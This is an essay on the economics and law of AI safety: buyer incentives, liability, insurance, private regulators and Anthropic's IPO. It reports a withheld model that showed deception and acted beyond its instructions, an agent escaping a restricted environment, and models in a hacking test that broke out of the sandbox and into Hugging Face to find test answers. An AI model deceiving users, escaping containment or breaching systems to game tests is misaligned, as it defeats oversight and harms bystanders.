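Suppose a risky system would bring an average profit of $10 million with a standard deviation of $8 million, and a safer one $9 million with a standard deviation of $4 million. The buyer values each system at its average profit minus λ times the standard deviation. If λ is 0.5, the safer system is worth $7 million and the risky one $6 million. If λ is 0.1, the risky system is worth more, at $9.2 million compared with $8.6 million. Tomei and his co-authors think that λ falls during periods of hype, which would mean that customers pay least for safety when companies are selling AI fastest.

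As they acknowledge, the formula counts only the buyer's own profits and losses. It also suggests that sellers can attract nervous customers without improving the product. They report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's legal losses) to keep up their sales. An indemnity narrows the range of outcomes for the customer without changing the model. It gives the provider a reason to prevent the losses it has promised to cover, but not losses for which nobody can sue its customers.

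### Startups that sell safety

A company can also sell safety as a separate product. Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety will spread this way. He used to run Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in such companies. One of them, Lucid Computing, gives customers cryptographic proof of where an AI model is running. Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses from cyberattacks, and the AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for AI agents. The buyers are mostly paying to protect themselves. The fund also backs companies working on biological threats, where most of the benefit would go to the public, so these companies' best customers may be governments.

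Ralston points to cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, as a close parallel. It shows that protection can be a large and profitable business. But customers need so much of it partly because software companies keep selling insecure software, and those customers are paying to protect themselves. His other example is air travel, which about five billion passengers a year trust without much thought. Airlines can't hide a crash, and the people at risk are mostly their own passengers and crew. Governments also certify aircraft and investigate accidents, so profit alone doesn't explain the industry's safety record.

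Companies that make AI safety tools have attracted both buyers and investors. F5, a network technology company, agreed in 2025 to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which protects companies' AI systems from attacks and data leaks. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining what happens inside a model, raised $50 million the same year. Both amounts are small compared with the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single funding round. Tomei and colleagues cite a forecast that the market for reducing AI risk will reach $276 billion by 2030. A sale such as CalypsoAI's is better evidence of a return, at least for its earlier investors, than forecasts and funding rounds, which show what investors hope for.

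Ralston asks whether AI safety companies can become profitable, lasting businesses and answers, "They must". But he concedes that markets alone probably can't deal with threats to human existence from misaligned AI, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, or a society that can no longer agree on what is real. He wants public investment, international cooperation and continued research to address these.

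### Safer for whom? The case of cars

Ford tried to sell its 1956 models on safety, with a campaign called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to cushion the driver came as standard, while seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but it had also done so the year before and had a popular new engine, so the result was weak evidence that safety doesn't sell. Many people in the industry drew that conclusion anyway. Car makers competed little on safety over the following decade, and most American drivers got seat belts only after Congress passed a safety law in 1966 and regulators required belts in new cars from 1968.

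Crash-test ratings later let buyers compare the safety of different cars. The US government began publishing results in 1979, and Euro NCAP, a testing body backed by governments and motoring clubs, followed in 1997. In its first round of tests, the Rover 100 earned one star out of four. Sales collapsed and Rover stopped making the car within a year, though its design dated from 1980 and was already due for replacement. Volvo earned four stars about five months after manufacturers complained that the rating was practically impossible to achieve.

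Euro NCAP also tested how badly each car would injure a pedestrian and published a separate score. Buyers could see both scores equally well, but they rewarded the kind of safety that protected them, and manufacturers improved the pedestrian scores much more slowly than the scores for people inside the car. European law set minimum standards for pedestrian protection from 2005, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian tests part of a single overall rating, so that a car that did badly on them could no longer get top marks.

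Buyers sometimes pay for safety that endangers others. A heavier car usually protects the people inside it, but Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found in *Pounds That Kill* (2014) that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 47%. If everyone buys a heavier car for protection, the roads may become no safer, and pedestrians are worse off.

### What investors do after a data breach

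Companies that lose personal data have given economists many chances to measure how investors punish carelessness. Researchers use an event study, which compares a company's share price with what it would probably have been without the bad news. They estimate the effect of the news, called the abnormal return, as

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **AR** is the abnormal return.
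- **R** is the change in the company's share price.
- **Rₘ** is the change in the whole market.
- **α** and **β** describe how the company's shares usually move in relation to the market, based on earlier trading.

If α is zero and β is 1.2, a 1% rise in the market should lift the shares by 1.2%. If they fall by 0.9% instead, the abnormal return is −2.1%.

Huseyin Cavusoglu and colleagues found the same average loss over two days in 2004, when they studied companies that had announced internet security breaches. In 2006, Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang found that privacy breaches had a smaller effect, a loss of about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, which soon faded. In 2021, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues explained some of the variation by showing that share prices fell significantly only when hackers took customers' financial information. In those cases, shareholders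 lost much more than the direct cost of the attack, and large companies' sales also grew more slowly afterwards.

Equifax, a credit-reporting company, is an exception. In 2017 it disclosed a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, most of whom had never chosen to deal with the company. Its main customers are lenders, and they mostly stayed. Revenue rose in both 2017 and 2018. Equifax's shares lost about a third of their value in just over a week but recovered in about two years. In 2019, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle legal claims by American regulators and consumers over the breach.

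The evidence on AI incidents comes mostly from single cases. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard turned out to contain a false claim about a space telescope. But Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have cared more about Google falling behind than about the error.

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco gives clearer evidence. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the accident. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise,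 ended the robotaxi business in December 2024. So harm to someone who isn't a customer can ruin an AI business, but here the losses began when a regulator suspended its permits.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was held back because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for further directions.

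This decision cost OpenAI money, though only OpenAI knows how much. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, says the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help, which businesses pay for. However, customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model that OpenAI had launched earlier that month, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company therefore lost a few weeks of the extra profit that GPT-6.1 would have earned over GPT-6, plus some of what it had spent developing the model.

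OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. An AI agent that lies to its user or takes unauthorised actions is a bad product, so a company that cared only about money might also have held the model back. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because another of its agents had escaped from a restricted training environment that month. Jain said the company wanted to be safe when developing models internally as well as when shipping them to users. The cancelled release is good evidence that safety tests can stop a profitable launch when the faults would hurt customers. It is weaker evidence about the hardest case for the market incentive argument, in which customers love a model that endangers only other people.

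### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 gave investors their first chance to buy stock in a leading AI company that had made safety its main selling point. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board.

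In the risk section of its IPO filing, Anthropic presents safety largely as a cost or a source of trouble. It warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its safety stance, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). The company also says that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reports. By June, the Pentagon said it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also tells investors that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

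In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company tried to sound like a normal business by playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's managers and bankers may have doubted that investors would reward expensive precautions.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the more basic objection that Anthropic's prospectus covers harms only insofar as they might cost the company money. He wants the company to publish a second document about harm to everyone else. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, including people wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and workers traumatised by labelling toxic content. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.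 The prospectus doesn't tell investors how much harm the company might do to people who have no claim against it.

The day before trading began, critics published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The critics accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company still wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety.

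Investors still bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares, a record for a share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the price rose 17% on the first day while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. That closing price valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, though Nolan says its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

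These figures support only limited conclusions. Newly listed American companies have gained an average of nearly 19% on their first day since 1980, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, so Anthropic's rise was ordinary. Researchers can't run a proper event study because the shares had no earlier trading to compare. It is also unclear whether the statement should have raised or lowered the price. An investor who believed that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI might have paid more for the shares. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that building such AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

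The offering shows that a company can raise a great deal of money with a reputation for caution, even when that reputation is publicly attacked, but not whether Anthropic would have been worth more or less with weaker safeguards. Morningstar advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

### Safety or advertising?

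A company can also profit from seeming safe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while giving too little attention to ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. Her criticism doesn't prove that Anthropic's safety work is fake. But customers who pay more because of a company's reputation for safety will pay the same whether or not its products are less dangerous.

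Schools that bought AI weapons scanners from Evolv Technologies were willing to pay for safety, and the company earned a return on selling it, but the schools had no good way to check what they were getting. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and avoided flagging harmless objects. According to the commission, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. Evolv settled and agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts.

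Customers of AI developers have a similar problem, even when a company publishes honest test results. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rise along with a model's general abilities and the computing power used to train it. A company can therefore report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. To show a separate improvement, it would have to show that its model scores better than others of similar ability.

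Corporate structure is just as hard for an outsider to evaluate. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Fortune that OpenAI presented each of its legal forms as a guarantee that its mission would restrain its investors, but that each failed to do so when the company needed capital. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and pressure from Microsoft and hundreds of employees brought him back within days. Anthropic's trust hasn't faced such a public test, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

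Car buyers didn't have to rely on manufacturers' safety claims, because Euro NCAP crashed the cars itself and used the same tests for every company. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could eventually do something similar for AI, if the evaluators can publish bad results and other developers give them access too. Even then, buyers would probably pay most attention to results about their own safety, as they did with cars.

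## Can liability, insurance and private regulators make safety pay?

Buyers pay for their own safety but rarely for a stranger's, so any financial incentive to protect strangers has to come from someone other than buyers. Courts can order a company to pay damages after an accident, and insurers can charge it for the risk beforehand. Some lawyers and economists would also let private companies compete to regulate AI developers. Supporters call these tools market solutions because they work through a company's financial self-interest.

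### Who pays after an accident?

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to other people, so preventing the harm saves it money. How much care this encourages depends on the rule. A company pays under a negligence rule only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose every AI developer runs the same standard safety tests, and one of them could spend another $40 million on research that would prevent $100 million of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, a court would probably find that the standard tests were reasonable care, so the research would save the developer nothing in damages. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages even if it had taken reasonable care, so the research would save it $100 million in expected damages.

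Courts don't have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tug companies didn't supply them. But Trout says that courts usually decide negligence cases by comparing the defendant's conduct with the industry's best practices. A judge could easily imagine a tug with a radio but would struggle to describe better AI safety tests.

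Victims must also show that the company could have foreseen the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it built a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the system pursues goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were.

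Customers face a further obstacle because software companies disclaim liability in their contracts. Courts rejected similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago but still enforce them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to the think-tank study *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026). These contracts can't stop bystanders from suing, because bystanders never signed them.

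Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. He would treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, which the law already considers abnormally dangerous. Victims would not have to prove fault, and developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no court yet expects.

Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can duplicate insurance people already have. Many injured people have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance often covers the same losses. Customers pay for the duplication through higher prices, and the gain in safety may not be worth it. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday injuries, but it matters less for a catastrophe, where losses would far exceed most victims' own insurance.

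### Punitive damages for a near miss

Neither rule gives a company a reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay for. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, while the company still has money.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. Ordinary damages would leave $950 billion uncovered, an expected shortfall of $950 million. Suppose the model also has a 5% chance of a related but smaller accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court would add $19 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected liability would rise by $950 million, equal to the shortfall. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer $475 million in expected punitive damages.

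The scheme depends on near misses being fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. The developer might also find a way to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. Courts would therefore need evidence that the two have the same causes, and experts could disagree widely about how close the developer came to a catastrophe.

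American constitutional law may be a bigger problem. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 190 times the compensation. Judges may consider the harm the person suing could have suffered, but the Court ruled in 2007, in a case against Philip Morris, that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Legislatures can't override these constitutional limits, though they could drop the usual requirement that the company acted maliciously or recklessly.

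A near miss occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a supposedly sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. The intrusion lasted most of four days but didn't reach customer data. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated.

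Ordinary damages would cover Hugging Face's losses, which were probably small for a company of OpenAI's size. Those damages wouldn't reflect the harm a more capable model might have done in four days. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the community's defences, but it had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage over it. OpenAI had not agreed by August.

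### The states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The main accusation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints describe ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

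OpenAI replied to the eight states' lawsuit that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. No court has decided whether the states' accusations are true.

These suits avoid some of the problems that private victims face. The states rely largely on consumer protection laws, which usually allow penalties for each violation, so they don't have to prove every victim's loss. They can also ask a court to change how the company behaves. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, which would be a much stronger remedy than damages. OpenAI is trying to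 keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

A law against deception, however, punishes a company for misdescribing its product, so OpenAI could partly comply by promising less. Most of the alleged harm is also to ChatGPT's own users, whom the market already protects to some extent. Iowa's separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents is more relevant to catastrophic risk, because Hugging Face was a bystander.

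Meta's experience suggests that suits like these can change a company's behaviour. In August 2026, it agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. The agreement didn't bind Meta's competitors, and Levy reports that the company quickly urged them to adopt similar measures. A company that has to pay for a precaution has reason to want its rivals to pay for it too. OpenAI has likewise said it wants policies that apply to the entire industry.

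### Insurers as regulators

Insurance turns a rare and enormous loss into a regular premium. In principle, the premium reflects how dangerous a company's activities are, so a safer company pays less. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the drop in care when someone else will bear the loss.

Suppose a developer pays $160 million a year for $2 billion of cover, and a $30 million precaution would halve the chance of a claim. If the insurer can verify the precaution and halves the premium, the developer saves $80 million and has a good reason to take it. If the insurer bases the premium on the developer's revenue, the precaution does not lower the premium, and the insurer will pay for most accidents anyway. The developer may then be less careful than it would have been without insurance.

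Trout proposes testing first whether something is distorting a company's decisions that an insurer could correct, and then whether the insurer will correct it despite moral hazard. He finds little to correct in ordinary product failures and much more in catastrophes that harm bystanders. One reason is that a disaster at a single AI company would damage the whole industry's reputation, and that company would bear only part of the damage.

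Whether insurers correct the problem depends largely on who owns them and how specialised they are. If one insurer pays to make a client safer, a competitor can then offer that client a lower premium and take the business. A mutual insurer has better incentives because its policyholders own it and keep the savings. Specialised insurers can also employ people who understand the technology.

Trout would therefore require only the leading AI developers to buy insurance, and only for specific catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would need about $2 billion or more in cover. They couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would do little to change the parent's behaviour. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, but he expects few to offer much more than $500 million.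 He hopes the developers would then form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

He contrasts this with a broad requirement for many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for that business, put little effort into studying catastrophes and exclude them if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves.

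Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, though he says it did not fund the research. He also argued for insurance with two of its founders, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. AIUC would gain if people generally believed that insurance makes AI safer. It is less obvious that the company would gain from this proposal, which would probably give a mutual a monopoly on cover far larger than AIUC offers. Still, Trout's claims about what insurers can do need checking against insurers' record.

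### The record in cybersecurity

Cyber insurance is the closest parallel, and its record is discouraging. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount how American officials met experts in 2012 to encourage the market's growth. The officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and reward customers for adopting them. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so better security often doesn't lower a customer's premium.

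One reason is that insurers find security hard to inspect. They rely mainly on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully say that it requires a second proof of identity at login but have forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Insurers also lack good data, because many attacks go unreported and attackers change their methods. They may even avoid collecting details of an incident, because the victims' lawyers could obtain them and use them against the policyholder. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry.

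Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder to inspect, and recommend that governments require audits, tests and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers. A more hopeful article in Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits cyber insurers with making two-factor authentication standard. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can use a questionnaire to require a simple precaution even if it can't tell how secure a company is overall.

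Trout makes a similar reply and adds that even a crude premium can discourage a company from deploying a risky product too widely. Schwarcz and Wolff offer strong evidence against leaving AI safety to ordinary insurers that compete for customers. Their evidence is weaker against a single mutual insurer with its own engineers, because the cyber insurance market never relied on one. But simple precautions are unlikely to be enough for a technology whose developers don't know how to make it safe.

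For now, insurers are mostly withdrawing from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from their policies, and that by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because someone alleged that AI was used. Other insurers have permission to use exclusions but have not yet done so.

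The remaining cover is small. AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million each, and a rival, Armilla, for up to $25 million. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. An insurance broker quoted by CSIS says insurers fear that one AI provider's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers normally assume that most of their customers won't have an accident in the same year, which is a poor assumption when the customers all use the same model.

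Some legal scholars think this gap will close by itself. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about compensation, but the cyber market shows that insurers can sell a product profitably without making their customers much safer.

### The nuclear precedent

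Nuclear power is the best example of insurers and companies policing a dangerous technology. In the 1950s, private insurers wouldn't offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and utilities wouldn't build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy the available insurance, promised public money for some of the damage above that coverage, and capped the operators' total liability.

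Each American power reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American power reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, whichever site had the accident. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims.

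The shared layer gives each owner a direct interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. But the cap makes the industry judgment-proof by law, however rich its companies are. Japan's government estimates the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, several times the American cap. It is hard to say whether the cap makes operators less careful, because an operator can lose a multi-billion-dollar plant in an accident even if it owes the neighbours nothing.

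Trout describes a specialised insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, that employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. Utilities also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to examine each plant, rates it and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives. The mutual that insures the plants themselves considers these ratings when setting premiums.

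Embarrassment in front of other executives didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987, the federal regulator learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and closed the plant. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left. The threat of closure gave INPO's criticism much more force.

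AI companies would find this system harder to copy. When INPO began, most American utilities were local monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes, and they could often recover safety costs through regulated prices. AI developers compete with each other and would worry about revealing secrets. Even so, a July 2026 report by staff of AIUC, Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers sketched a similar arrangement, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. As with reactors, a fund that every developer had to replenish would give each of them a reason to inspect the most careless.

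### Regulators for hire

A regulatory market would go further and make private companies the regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the best-known design.

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it.
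3. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one.
4. The regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

Private regulators are attractive because they could pay well enough to hire AI experts and could change their rules faster than a legislature can. An AI company would gain from finding a regulator with efficient methods, and the regulator should be kept from being too lenient by the threat of losing its own licence.

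That threat works best when accidents are common enough to count. Within months, officials could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under two regulators. Catastrophes are too rare to compare this way. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster among each regulator's clients, and a careless regulator allows 1%. The careless regulator would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with 99% for one that meets the target. Officials would have to judge regulators by near misses and test results, which requires much of the expertise they hoped private regulators would provide.

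Paying regulators for results can also backfire. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, AI companies see what they chose, and the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If the government rewards auditors only for catching unsafe companies, a good auditor may earn nothing, because the companies it audits may behave safely. For example, if good methods cost an extra $10 million and the only reward is a $50 million bounty, an auditor that deters every company from unsafe behavior loses $10 million.

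One proposal is for the government to pay every auditor except those it finds have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In a model of this scheme, the payments attract good auditors, and the scheme balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does when the risks are uncertain. It works only if the government can discover the auditors' mistakes.

The model matches companies with auditors, so it leaves out the danger that companies will shop for a lenient one. Weil compares this danger to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued risky securities could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. CSIS replies that the government would license AI verifiers, and that two state proposals would forbid a verifier's staff to own shares in the companies they check. CSIS's study received funding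 from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing approach. CSIS's reply is incomplete, because a verifier with few possible clients has a strong reason to please them even if its staff own no shares.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had their work spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Governments could use the same design for AI audits, but most current proposals let the developer choose its auditor, as the White House accord does.

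### A licence in exchange for immunity

Legislatures have mostly considered voluntary versions. In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who soon afterwards joined the Trump administration, proposed that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to be certified would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure that liability creates. If the certifying body is lax, the public loses the safeguards of both certification and liability.

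California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, offered a similar bargain. The state would license private bodies to certify systems, and certification would bring a shield against liability. The bill had not become law by August 2026. An Ohio bill, still in committee then, would make courts presume that the company behind a verified system was not liable. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a serious risk.

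Connecticut passed a more cautious law in June 2026. It will license up to five verifiers in a pilot that begins in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and verification will count as evidence in court without deciding the case. The state's university will evaluate the results. This seems a sensible way to find out whether private verification works before offering companies much in return for it.

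The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make verification compulsory. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could remove some existing protections before anyone knows how well the new verifiers perform.

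### Taxes, subsidies and government orders

Governments can also charge developers directly for the risks they create. Trout suggests that the state could do this for disasters too large for private insurers to cover, which would work much like a tax. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and its developer could pay $50 billion. A charge equal to the expected harm beyond that limit would be $1.9 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $950 million, even though it could never pay for the disaster. But if officials overestimated the risk tenfold, the charge would be ten times what it should be.

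Fines for poor precautions would have to be large to work. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar accident, the fine had to exceed $205 million. But California's SB 53 limits financial penalties, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

Subsidies are more popular with companies but would be expensive. In the same example, the government would have to pay 95% of the developer's safety costs before the developer chose the best level of spending. Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research to claim the money. Subsidies make more sense for research that everyone can use. Weil, an advocate of liability, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone won't produce enough of this research.

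Government purchasing can create a market for a precaution before ordinary buyers want it. In 1964, Congress told the agency that buys federal vehicles to set safety standards for them, and several of these standards soon became the basis of rules for all new American cars. Tomei and colleagues count procurement among the main market tools for governing AI. But the effect depends on what the government wants, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

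### How much of this is a market?

Voluntary insurance comes closest to a market solution. AIUC insures AI agents that pass its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter, and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs has bought a policy. But AIUC's clients are buying protection against their own losses. Without liability, they would have little reason to insure against harm to strangers, and the insurer would have little reason to prevent it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this objection when a California policy group suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

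Liability is a public rule that private parties enforce. Victims decide whether to sue and companies decide how to avoid being sued, but judges and legislators decide what counts as harm and who must pay. Trout's mutual would need a law that forces developers to buy its policies and rules out cheaper ways to comply. Subsidies and taxes are government policy, although companies can choose the cheapest way to respond.

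Regulatory markets need the most from the state. It has to define acceptable risk, compel companies to take part, and identify bad regulators before a disaster happens. Private regulators could still be useful, since competition among them may produce better tests than a public agency would. But a government with few AI experts of its own would struggle to judge whether a test is better or just easier to pass.

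Companies can contest all of these rules. They can lobby for damage caps or broad immunity, and challenge large punitive awards under the due process clause. They could also challenge a duty to report incidents to insurers or officials as compelled speech. A developer that expects to win has less reason to spend on safety now, so the rules lose some of their effect even while they remain in force.

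## Has international cooperation spread safer technology better than profit has?

National taxes, lawsuits and insurance rules bind only the developers that a country's courts and officials can reach. A government that makes its own AI companies spend more on safety may fear that foreign rivals will overtake them, and a dangerous foreign model could still harm its citizens. A treaty could cover everyone, but countries join treaties by choice and can usually leave. The histories of ozone depletion and climate change suggest when treaties work despite this, and when a cheap technology spreads without one.

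### Three countries out of a hundred

Nobody can force a country to keep its promises to other countries, except in a few areas such as investment treaties, where national courts enforce awards. Other treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep them. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) modelled such treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found that they can do little to improve matters.

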